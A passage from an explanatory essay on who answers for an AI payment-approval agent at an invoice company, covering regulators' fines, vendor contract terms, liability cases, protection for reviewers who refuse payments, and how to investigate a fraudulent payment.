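Rules for senior managers can apply to people who never see an approval prompt. In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. A supplier had assured the bank that it was ready, and the officer hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank tested that assurance adequately. An executive could make a similar mistake by accepting a provider's assurance that "a person approves every payment" without asking how many errors that person catches.

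The invoice company isn't a bank, so this regime doesn't apply to it, though directors of British companies must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. The company can still copy the useful part by naming one executive who answers for the agent and recording the test results that executive saw before approving its use.

Contracts often move responsibility towards the customer. Software providers commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output, require the customer to review it and cap damages at about a year's fees. Mitchell and colleagues criticise industry guidelines and messages in AI products for urging users to "audit" and "double-check" output while giving them almost no effective way to do so. If the invoice company accepts a review requirement, it may be promising to catch errors that the product's own prompt hides.

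These terms have limits. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a business's standard terms. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a maker of hiring software, on the theory that the maker acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The court didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals and don't cover a company's financial losses.

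The invoice company would do better to negotiate before it signs. It could ask the provider to announce changes to default permissions, to preserve logs after an incident, and to accept liability when a prompt displays something the software had no evidence for. A small customer may not get all of this, but a refusal helps it judge how far to trust the approval screen.

### After a refusal or a loss

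Reviewers also need protection when they refuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe a worry among ethicists that people will rely too much on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from the advice. The EU's platform work rules forbid such punishment, but they don't cover an accounts manager. The company could state in its policy that it won't discipline anyone for refusing in good faith, even if the payment was genuine and the supplier complained about the delay. Anyone who overrules a refusal should have to approve the action in their own name.

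After a loss, the company should investigate more than the approval itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines failures at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. For the Alder Packaging payment, an investigator would ask why the manager didn't open the supplier's history, why the prompt showed a claim without its source, and why the software kept sending requests after the manager had reached the daily ceiling.

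The investigator could also mix the original request in with harmless ones and give them all to several other reviewers, with the same screen and workload. If most of the reviewers approve the original request, disciplining the accounts manager won't prevent the next loss. If most refuse it, the manager may need training or a different job. Either way, the company should search its records for other suppliers whose phone number changed shortly before their bank details, because the thief may have tried more than one.
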